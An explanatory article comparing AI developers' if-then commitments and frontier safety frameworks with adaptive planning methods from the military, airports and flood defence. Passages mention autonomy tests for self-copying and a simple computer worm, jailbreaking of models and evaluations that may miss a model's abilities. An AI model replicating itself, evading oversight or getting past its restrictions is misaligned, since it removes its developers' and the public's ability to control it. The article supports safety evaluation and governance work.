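# If-then commitments in AI governance as trigger-based adaptive planning

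## Signposts and triggers in planning before AI

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise that if a future model proves to have a certain dangerous capability, development or deployment will wait until certain safeguards are in place. Companies began publishing such promises in 2023. By then, planners in other fields had worked for three decades on a similar approach, called adaptive planning, for armies, airports and flood defences. In adaptive planning, planners act now, monitor the conditions on which the plan depends, and prepare in advance the actions they will take if those conditions change.

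### Planning without agreed probabilities

Ordinary planning starts from a forecast. An airport operator estimates passenger numbers twenty years ahead, works out how many runways and terminals that implies, and builds them. *Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) gives several cases where this approach failed. Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, adopted a twenty-year plan in 1995 that was obsolete by 1999 because traffic grew faster than planners expected. Montréal's Mirabel airport opened in 1975, when forecasters expected 40 million passengers a year by 2025, but it closed to passengers in 2004. Some forecasts were too low and others too high, so a general rule of forecasting higher or lower would not have helped.

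*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) traces such failures to deep uncertainty, which forecasting cannot handle. Uncertainty is deep when experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how much the various outcomes matter. Choosing a supermarket queue involves a milder uncertainty because past queues give usable odds, but nobody has such odds on whether an airport's main airline will leave within fifteen years.

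Adaptive planning is useful for questions that more research cannot settle today but time will. In *Adapt or Perish*, Walker (2014) compares it with three alternatives: preparing for the worst case, making sure the system recovers quickly from whatever happens, and choosing a fixed plan that does tolerably well across many futures. Preparing for the worst is expensive and can still leave planners unprepared for what actually happens. In adaptive planning, planners expect to change the plan and decide beforehand how they will do so.

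### Assumption-based planning

One of the earliest of these methods came out of the US Army's attempt to plan its doctrine thirty years ahead, around the time the Soviet bloc was collapsing. The Army had been extrapolating from trends, which was no longer much use. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report from the research institute RAND, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) instead proposed a five-step method that starts with an existing plan and identifies its assumptions.

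Planners first list the plan's assumptions, meaning every assertion about the future that the plan depends on, whether or not it is written down. The RAND team counted 23 assumptions in a draft doctrine called AirLand Battle-Future, eight of them implicit.

The next step is to find the assumptions that could make the plan fail if they proved false. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. Dewar (2002) later adopted the term "load-bearing" in a book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*. The draft doctrine's assumption that American long-range weapons would remain effective was load-bearing. Its assumption that the Army would fight alongside allies was not, because operations would stay the same without them. To find events that might break assumptions, RAND asked sixteen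 experts to imagine waking from a thirty-year sleep and guess what the Army now did by asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible.

For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners then choose signposts, which they monitor for changes that would show the plan needs changing. In the last two steps, they choose actions to take in the meantime. Shaping actions try to influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, you have a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is shaping, and asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow theirs is hedging.

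Dewar and colleagues illustrate the later steps with the oil company Shell, drawing on a book by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field, which made sense only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35 percent of oil and gas from the Soviet Union, and a political thaw could end that agreement. Shell's planners therefore looked for Soviet figures who might lead a thaw. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist he brought to Moscow in 1985. Shell hedged by working to cut the platform's cost and declining to buy other oil firms at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier. This is a single success chosen in hindsight, and Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term result can prove a planning method.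 They fall back on a weaker test, which is whether planners find the method useful.

Dewar and colleagues' report also includes a rule for deciding which actions can wait. An action can wait for the signpost if planners expect warning that an assumption is failing early enough to complete the action. If they expect no warning, they ask whether they could still act fast enough once the assumption had plainly failed. Actions that fail these tests are candidates to take now. Egypt's anti-tank weapons came as a surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and Dewar and colleagues cite that as a reason to hedge now against a similar shock to American long-range weapons.

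### Triggers and prepared responses

In assumption-based planning, a signpost can alert planners without determining what they do next. Warren Walker and two co-authors went further in 2001 with the approach now known as dynamic adaptive planning. In this approach, the signpost is the variable planners monitor, and the trigger is the value of that variable at which they take an action they have already prepared, called a contingent action. Preparing one can mean finishing the engineering design or securing political support and funding years before anyone knows whether the trigger will be reached.

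Marchau and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A defensive action protects the plan without changing it, a corrective action adjusts the plan, and a capitalizing action takes advantage of an opportunity. Reassessment is for when events have undermined the plan's basic goals or assumptions, and planners start over using what they have learned.

Schiphol airport is the standard worked example. Kwakkel and colleagues devised the plan as an illustration, and the airport never adopted it. The trigger values, which Marchau and colleagues print in a revised version, only show the form such values take. The plan aims to keep Schiphol's market share and limit the harm flying does to the region. It begins with measures that make sense in most futures, such as noise insulation and more efficient use of the existing runways. It also includes designs for a new runway and terminal, but leaves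 open whether to build either.

One assumption is that Schiphol can offer its full capacity in most weather. Southwesterly winds cut hourly capacity almost in half, and climate change might make them more common. The signpost is the number of days a year with crosswinds, and the trigger is more than 50 such days in two consecutive years. At that point the operator begins to carry out the plan for the new runway, which is possible because the design is already prepared as a hedge.

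| Condition the plan relies on | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity holds up in most weather | Days a year with crosswinds | Over 50, two years in a row | Start on the new runway (defensive) |
| KLM keeps Schiphol as its hub | Share of KLM–Air France flights moved elsewhere | 25% | Attract other airlines (defensive) |
| | | 50% | Convert the terminal for passengers who do not change planes (corrective) |
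| | | 80% | Reassess the whole plan |
| Noise affects no more people than before | Number of people affected | Up 2% | Expand insulation (defensive) |
| | | Up 5% | Limit take-off and landing slots (corrective) |
| | | Up 7.5% | Reassess the whole plan |
| Low-cost airlines fly mainly short routes | Profits of long-haul low-cost airlines | Two years of profit | Court them with better transfers and stands (capitalizing) |

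The KLM and noise rows show that one signpost can have several triggers. A small change in the signpost leads to a minor response and a large one reopens the plan, so the operator has an option between doing nothing and starting again.

Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*, ran computer experiments across a large range of possible futures for Schiphol and found a narrower spread of outcomes under an adaptive plan than under a conventional master plan. The adaptive plan exposed the airport to fewer bad results and gave up little of the upside. These results support the design, but they are much weaker evidence that an airport's owners would spend the money, or cap their own growth, when a trigger arrived. Marchau and colleagues list politicians' possible resistance to committing to actions in advance as one of the method's weaknesses.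 Monitoring also costs money for as long as the plan lasts, and if no trigger is ever reached, the preparations may have been wasted.

### Lead time

A trigger is useful only if it leaves time to respond. Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a planning method that Marjolijn Haasnoot of the Dutch water institute Deltares and her colleagues published in 2013, focuses mainly on this problem. New national climate scenarios in 2006 had forced Dutch planners to update every strategy that relied on the old ones, and the government wanted a method less tied to any one set. Planners using the pathways method therefore start by working out the conditions under which a measure would stop meeting its objective, such as how much sea-level rise a dike can withstand. They then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might occur.

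Planners then find the last safe date for a decision by subtracting the lead time, which is how long a response needs from the first studies until it works, from the expected date of failure. Planners can calculate the highest safe trigger in the same way. If a dike is adequate up to a sea-level rise of H, the sea is rising at a rate r, and a replacement takes L years, the trigger can be no higher than H − rL. In an invented example, a dike is good for one metre, the sea rises 10 millimetres a year and the lead time is 30 years, so planners must act by the time the sea has risen 70 centimetres. If the sea rises twice as fast, they must act by 40 centimetres, and a trigger set at 70 would be far too late.

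Lead times are uncertain. Kwakkel and colleagues recount that Boston's Logan airport started building a runway in the early 1970s but could not open it until 2006 because of new regulations and local opposition. The Schiphol table gives no lead time for that airport's own runway, so two years of bad winds might give enough warning to build it or might come decades too late.

Some planners add a warning signal before the trigger. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a New Zealand study of coastal flooding, the signal shows that the trigger is approaching, and the trigger starts a change of plan before flooding reaches a harmful level.

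### Good and bad signposts

Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts to be unambiguous and genuine, and found it harder to make them unambiguous. For the assumption about long-range weapons, they had good candidates, such as a rival's public demonstration of a countermeasure. The usual delay between demonstration and deployment gave a rough timetable. They also considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, but could find no single event that would show this had happened. One UN intervention would prove little, and so would three out of four. Because an adversary may send false messages, they preferred signposts that are hard to fake.

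The fullest treatment comes from the Delta Programme, the Dutch government's long-term plan for flood protection and fresh water. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) ask whether planners can measure a signpost, whether it changes early enough to cover the lead time, and how often it would mislead them. A false alarm leads to spending on defences nobody needs yet, while a missed signal can leave a region unprotected. They add that a signpost must be convincing to the people with power to act and fit the way their institutions make decisions.

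These requirements conflict. Politicians care about flood damage, so a rise in it would persuade them. But severe floods are rare and have many causes, and a trend in damage may take decades to show. Global sea level gives a clearer and earlier signal, but it is further removed from what local officials are responsible for. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend watching both kinds of signal.

Haasnoot and colleagues also tested how soon a signal would appear. They looked for a trend in each year's peak rain shortfall, using many artificial weather records for a future with 4°C of warming by 2100. In half the records, the trend became statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average summer river flow took roughly ten years longer to become significant. Planners can get an earlier signal by accepting weaker evidence, but they will get more false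 alarms. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that a weak signal can justify further research, but that a large investment usually needs a strong one because more is at stake. They warn that waiting for any signal may be too risky for flood defences that take decades to build.

In 2018, the Delta Programme, one of the best-developed public examples of adaptive planning, had signposts but not the numerical triggers that the full method requires. It treated a detectable trend as the signal, so people still had to judge when a trend called for action.

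The programme assigned monitoring to a Signal Group of ten experts from several research institutes and left some measurements to regional bodies. Dewar and colleagues had already advised planners to name a monitor for each signpost, often outside their own organisation. Intelligence agencies, for example, are better placed than doctrine writers to follow foreign weapons. In their approach, planners identify the threats and recommend actions, and leaders choose which to adopt. The Schiphol example doesn't cover this division of roles, because Kwakkel and colleagues deliberately set aside the conflicts among the parties involved. In their table, the operator whose growth a trigger would limit could also count the people affected by noise.

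### Three terms from AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what any current model can do, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. A capability evaluation tests whether a model has, or is close to having, a dangerous capability, such as effectively helping a novice make a biological weapon. Model weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's controls and train it further for other purposes.

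## The first company policies and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to May 2024

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, became the first major AI company to publish if-then commitments, in a document it called a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). "Scaling" means making models more capable through more computing power or better training methods. The idea came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous capabilities. A week after Anthropic's release, ARC Evals published a general description of what such a policy should contain. The team then became an independent nonprofit and announced in December that it had changed its name to METR.

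### METR's description

According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a developer uses an RSP to state which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. METR wanted each policy to have five components:

- Limits: the observations that would show it is, or may well be, unsafe to continue scaling.
- Protections: the measures needed to contain catastrophic risks.
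- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early signs that a model is nearing a limit.
- Response: a readiness to pause if a model passes a limit and protections cannot improve quickly.
- Accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its word and does not change the policy hastily or in secret.

In adaptive planning terms, the limits are triggers, the evaluations monitor the signposts, and the pause is a contingent action.

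METR's main example is biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work that now takes real expertise, the developer would have to ensure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the weights and get around the restrictions. If it could not stop users from getting the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and build no more such models until its security improved. For capabilities that might lead to human extinction, METR suggested that a developer could commit to an indefinite pause, because adequate protections might require major scientific advances.

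METR hoped to attract both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. Neither group had to change its estimate of the risk, because development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and continue otherwise. Adaptive planners handle disagreements about probability in much the same way. METR acknowledged that the arrangement works only if the tests for those capabilities are accurate. It warned that the science was very new and that developers might not find tests that caught real dangers without constantly raising false alarms. People who expect the tests to miss the danger have little reason to accept the arrangement.

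METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It offered RSPs as a first step that companies could take themselves, and as practice for regulation that might later include outside audits and international enforcement. METR edited its statement of this view in October 2023 because some readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation or an immediate global pause.

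Another problem was that RSPs could increase the risk if cautious developers slowed down while reckless ones continued. METR therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue past its limits if it believed that its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted other ways to prevent that, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for every developer, including itself.

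An escape clause makes a policy easier to adopt, but the developer itself decides whether the conditions for using it are met. Once the developer uses the clause, its main remaining obligation is to admit the danger. METR thought developers would work harder on protections to avoid that admission.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) organised its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level matches a range of capabilities with the safeguards they require. ASL-1 is for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities but no significant risk of catastrophe yet. It defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths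 or hundreds of billions of dollars, directly caused by a model.

Anthropic defined only the levels up to ASL-3 because nobody had yet built an ASL-4 model, whereas biosafety officials know which pathogens belong at their highest level. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

A model can reach ASL-3 through its potential for misuse or through its autonomy. It meets the misuse threshold if it substantially increases the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic had no numerical trigger for the misuse threshold. It was still working with biosecurity experts to decide which attacks mattered and how to test for them.

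Anthropic did set a numerical trigger for autonomy, which meant early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. It listed five sample tasks, each taking a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the trigger if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five. Anthropic described the tasks as placeholders and expected to change them.

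The ASL-3 safeguards consist of containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures address the danger of merely possessing the model, and Anthropic promised to have them in place before training an ASL-3 model. Security would have to be strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Deployment measures cover use of the model, including by Anthropic's own staff. Leading experts would red-team the model, spending dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic could deploy the model only if they failed. It would also use automated systems to monitor for misuse.

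Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if its models advanced faster than these safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. According to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, which Anthropic's chief executive delivered in November 2023, several teams had to speed up hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 safeguards before the company had an ASL-3 model.

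Anthropic's exception was much narrower than METR's escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help in the defence. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible. Commercial rivalry alone would not qualify. Anthropic also ruled out counting other companies' language models as part of the existing risk when it measured how much risk a model added.

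Anthropic could more easily avoid a commitment by amending the policy. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it. In a later forum discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, one commenter argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and doubted that Anthropic would pause until its safeguards were sufficient.

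### The safety buffer

Thorough tests take time and may require extra training, so Anthropic could not test a model continuously during training. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train the model if methods had not improved.

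A model could become dangerous between two tests. To prevent this, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger early and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of D, the trigger should fire at D/6. The worst case is a model that only just misses the trigger, because training then continues until the next test, at four times as much effective compute:

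4 × D/6 = 2D/3

The model now sets off the trigger, and effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to reach D. In general, if the buffer is b and the interval between tests is k, the remaining margin is b/k. If b/k is less than 1, a model can become dangerous before anyone tests it again.

Anthropic's calculation resembles the one for a dike. Planners subtract the expected rise when the sea rises by a fixed amount each year, but Anthropic divides by the expected growth because it measures growth in multiples.

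Anthropic wanted the extra margin so that training could continue safely during the tests, but it would not last long. Amodei told the summit that available computing power was growing eightfold a year, and at that rate a 1.5-fold rise takes about ten weeks. Effective compute would grow faster, because it also includes improvements in methods. Building missing safeguards could take far longer than the margin allows, and Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to need several years of planning. The margin is therefore meant to provide a timely warning, and a pause would have to cover the rest of the time needed to build the safeguards.

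The arithmetic also assumes that Anthropic can tell how far a model is from D, but an October 2024 review in the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026) casts doubt on this. The company found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. It had instead relied on observation and rough predictions, and considered the resulting risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

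If a trigger fired before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If the model was close to the danger level, Anthropic could resume training only once the next level's containment measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write new tests, update the policy and continue.

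According to METR (2024), better tests are often the right response to an early alarm, since expensive safeguards may be unnecessary. But a company under intense pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wants, and the public would then have less reason to trust the original commitment.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other leading developers soon published policies of the same general kind, now often called frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published in December, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each was rated low, medium, high or critical. In the weapons category, a model was low risk if it was no more useful than a textbook. It was medium risk if it gave existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat, high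 if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, and critical if it gave such help to anyone at all.

OpenAI scored each model's risks before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if every such score was high or lower. This let OpenAI keep developing a model rated high while it tried to make the model safe to release. A high score before safeguards also required stronger security against theft.

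OpenAI's rules also applied when it forecast that a model would reach a given risk level, because some safeguards take a long time to build. In one example, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI would then stop training that model until adequate safeguards were ready. A forecast can provide more lead time than a test result, but it is easier to dispute. OpenAI called its risk levels speculative, and its sample test results used "X%" in place of actual figures.

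The framework was clearer about who would decide. A Preparedness team would run the tests and report to a Safety Advisory Group, which would make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they chose, would decide with or without the group's participation, and the board could reverse the decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. The company asked how a model might cause severe harm and identified the minimum capabilities the model would need. It called these thresholds Critical Capability Levels and listed seven across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats.

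Google DeepMind aimed to run "early warning evaluations" at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a model. The tests would have a buffer of at least sixfold. With the minimum buffer, b/k is 6/6, or 1, so a model that just missed the trigger could reach the Critical Capability Level by its next test. A larger buffer or more frequent tests would add a safety margin.

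Google DeepMind's planned response was also less definite. The company described several grades of security and deployment safeguards but did not yet assign them to particular capability levels. It would write a response plan after a model passed the warning tests. If safeguards were not ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, added that the plan should weigh the overall benefits and risks. They aimed to have the framework fully in operation by early 2025.

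Google DeepMind therefore had a signpost and the outline of a trigger, but had left much of the contingent action for later.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Tests for ASL-3 capabilities at every 4x rise in effective compute and every three months | Risk scores in four categories, with new tests after any rise above 2x | Early-warning tests at every 6x rise and every three months of fine-tuning |
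| Trigger | A passed warning test, intended to come 6x below the danger level | A high or critical score, measured or forecast | A passed warning test, at least 6x below a Critical Capability Level |
| Response if safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay deployment | No deployment above medium risk, no further development above high | Hold development or deployment, or take other steps |
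| Decision-maker | A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance; the board approves policy changes | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not named |

### Where the idea came from

METR and the companies acknowledged the people and organizations whose work they drew on. METR credited Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach when it announced its policy. Amodei told the UK summit that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested the approach, and he described each safety level as having an "if-then structure". OpenAI linked to METR's post. Google DeepMind listed METR, Anthropic and OpenAI among its sources and thanked METR for its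 expertise.

None of these documents cites the literature on adaptive planning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to RAND, which published *Assumption-Based Planning* in 1993, but only for its work on protecting model weights. Anthropic names only one precedent for its safety levels, the biosafety system. People involved may have known about adaptive planning, but the documents show only a resemblance between the two approaches.

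The idea also reached governments quickly. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for a similar approach of the same name, and Google DeepMind later cited British guidance on it.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The group included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the 16 had not helped develop the earlier policies. More organisations joined by February 2025, according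 to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, due in France in early 2025. AGORA has an archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, monitor how close their models are to those thresholds, and explain what they will do if a model reaches one. They may develop or deploy such a model further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

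The companies had a lot of freedom in how they did this. They could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. They were to seek advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but would set the thresholds and judge the remaining risk themselves. The main constraint was that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Most signatories had agreed at Seoul to write if-then commitments later, and the strength of those commitments would depend on what each company wrote.

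At the end of the summit, participating governments also took up some of METR's concerns. They recognised severe risks from AI that could evade human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's term for one of its main examples. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reports that the governments agreed to work with companies on safeguards.

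The company commitments were voluntary. The text in AGORA contains no penalty for breaking them and gives no outside body the power to enforce them. Companies could change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained why, and could withhold sensitive information from the public while sharing more with trusted parties. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement in the government's press release but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

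There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. When Computer Weekly asked about mandatory commitments, the responsible British department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

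## Karnofsky's general account in 2024, compared with adaptive planning

In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute for international affairs, published Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The paper describes the form that company policies shared, though each policy had its own vocabulary. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and he credits the term "if-then commitments" to an earlier paper. In a December follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He had joined Anthropic by July 2025, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

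In Karnofsky's general form, if an AI model has capability X, it requires safeguards Y, and the developer delays deployment, development or both until those safeguards are ready. A regulator could impose the same rule. Like METR, Karnofsky hoped this approach would appeal to people who disagree about the risk. The Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions similarly advises coastal planners that communities resisting burdensome measures may accept them more readily if the thresholds and actions are settled in advance.

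### The weapons example

Karnofsky works through one case in detail, in which a model could stand in for an expert adviser to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to help, and very few of them would want to. A capable model available to everyone would remove that protection.

The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent. His novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

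The required protections against misuse and theft resemble those in METR's weapons example. Karnofsky adds that a developer unable to provide them should not even store the model until it can. In practice, such a developer would probably have to pause development when tests showed a model getting close to the capability that triggers the requirement.

In the most direct test, researchers would ask novices to make the weapon with the model's help and compare them with novices working without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using harmless materials, but such trials are expensive and slow. They could also have a human expert advise participants over chat in place of the model. This would show where novices most need help, though it wouldn't measure any model's ability, and researchers could use the transcripts to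 write questions for automated tests. It would also check whether expert advice is as useful to novices as the scenario assumes. In the cheapest tests, which were also the most common in 2024, researchers just ask the model questions about biology or chemistry.

A model that fails these simple tests is probably below the threshold, because any model that could guide a novice through the whole task should be able to answer the questions. Passing does not establish that a model is above the threshold.

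A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out its abilities, because better prompts, further training or extra tools might reveal some they missed. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models. In one trial, people using the model without safeguards answered harmful biology questions slightly more accurately than people with internet search alone. On some biological design tests, the new model did worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic suspected that it had not drawn out the model's full ability. A safety buffer leaves some room for abilities that testers miss. High scores can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised similar questions.

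For deployment, Karnofsky's options include training the model to refuse, using AI to monitor requests, and removing dangerous knowledge from the model. A red team would then test these measures. In 2024, users could still "jailbreak" models, or talk them out of their restrictions, for almost any task. Karnofsky saw no guarantee that researchers would solve this problem by any particular date. He therefore valued the commitment partly as a planning tool, because a company that expects a model to reach the threshold in N years can work out which teams it needs to build up now.

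### Limits Karnofsky acknowledged

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could fully rule out a dangerous capability, partly because later improvements can add abilities to a finished model. He also thought if-then commitments were unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents, where responding to problems as they appear may work better than committing in advance. Developers may prepare for the wrong dangers, although some safeguards, such as protecting model weights, would help against many of them.

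Enforcement was a larger problem. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he expected any given capability to become cheaper and spread to more developers. In his rough timetable, more organisations would publish commitments over one or two years, industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be possible after about two years.

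Rules that bind only some developers could cause the careful ones to fall behind. Karnofsky's partial remedy was an escape clause that would let a developer drop its commitments if someone not following them was close to building a more capable model. His short version omits METR's conditions but refers readers to METR's wording. He hoped this situation was not imminent, because the next generation of leading models would probably come from a few companies interested in if-then commitments. That hope depends on a forecast about rivals, although if-then commitments are meant to reduce the need for forecasts.

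### Choosing the thresholds

By December 2024, companies had published thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky proposed five criteria, including that there must be a plausible way for the capability to cause harm and that the capability might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage must also be very high, with a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, or both. For comparison, he cited an estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, caused $10 billion in damage.

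The safeguards must also be difficult to put in place. If they are quick and cheap, a developer can adopt them as soon as the danger seems somewhat plausible, without an elaborate commitment. Dewar and colleagues' rule about which actions can wait also depends on how long a response takes. Karnofsky also excludes dangers that society could contain after the first incidents. For example, if criminals began using a model for large-scale fraud, banks might improve their defences before losses became catastrophic.

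In principle, Karnofsky wants safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. But he does not quantify "nontrivial" or "substantial". A 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, while a 10 percent chance is $10 billion. Whether a costly pause is worthwhile could depend on which probability is right.

He suggested six thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for novices and one for state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks, though he thought the case that these could cause very high damage was weaker. The last two are making professional persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

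His last criterion is that a threshold must be specific enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that developers could in principle run within about a year. In a limit eval for cyberattacks, experts like those in a moderately resourced state programme would use the model to attempt difficult attacks on organisations that had agreed to take part. In one for persuasion, a specialist would build a campaign around the model, and an experiment would compare the campaign's cost per changed vote with that of conventional methods.

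Limit evals make vague thresholds more definite. They also help in designing cheaper tests, since any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass a useful cheap test. A model that passed the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could then show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly. A limit eval is therefore better as a backstop than as the first trigger, because little lead time may be left once a model passes it.

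### Should a policy state the risk it accepts?

Simeon Campos, who was working on AI standards for European and international bodies, objected in October 2023 that responsible scaling policies left out basic parts of risk management. The policies started from capabilities, whereas other industries usually start by stating how likely and how severe a harm they will accept. Those industries then search systematically for ways the harm could happen, estimate the risk of each, and reduce the risks until they fall within the limit.

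Campos pointed to a threshold in METR's early material, which a model would reach if it let most people with a life sciences degree match specialists in developing a biological weapon. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, nobody could say whether a model that let a tenth of them do so would be acceptable. Anthropic had called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. The American nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep the theoretical rate of core damage to once in 10,000 years. Campos proposed that an independent panel estimate, among other things, the yearly chance that someone would steal an ASL-3 model. Campos also thought an escape clause destroyed the commitment, because every company considers itself one of the responsible companies.

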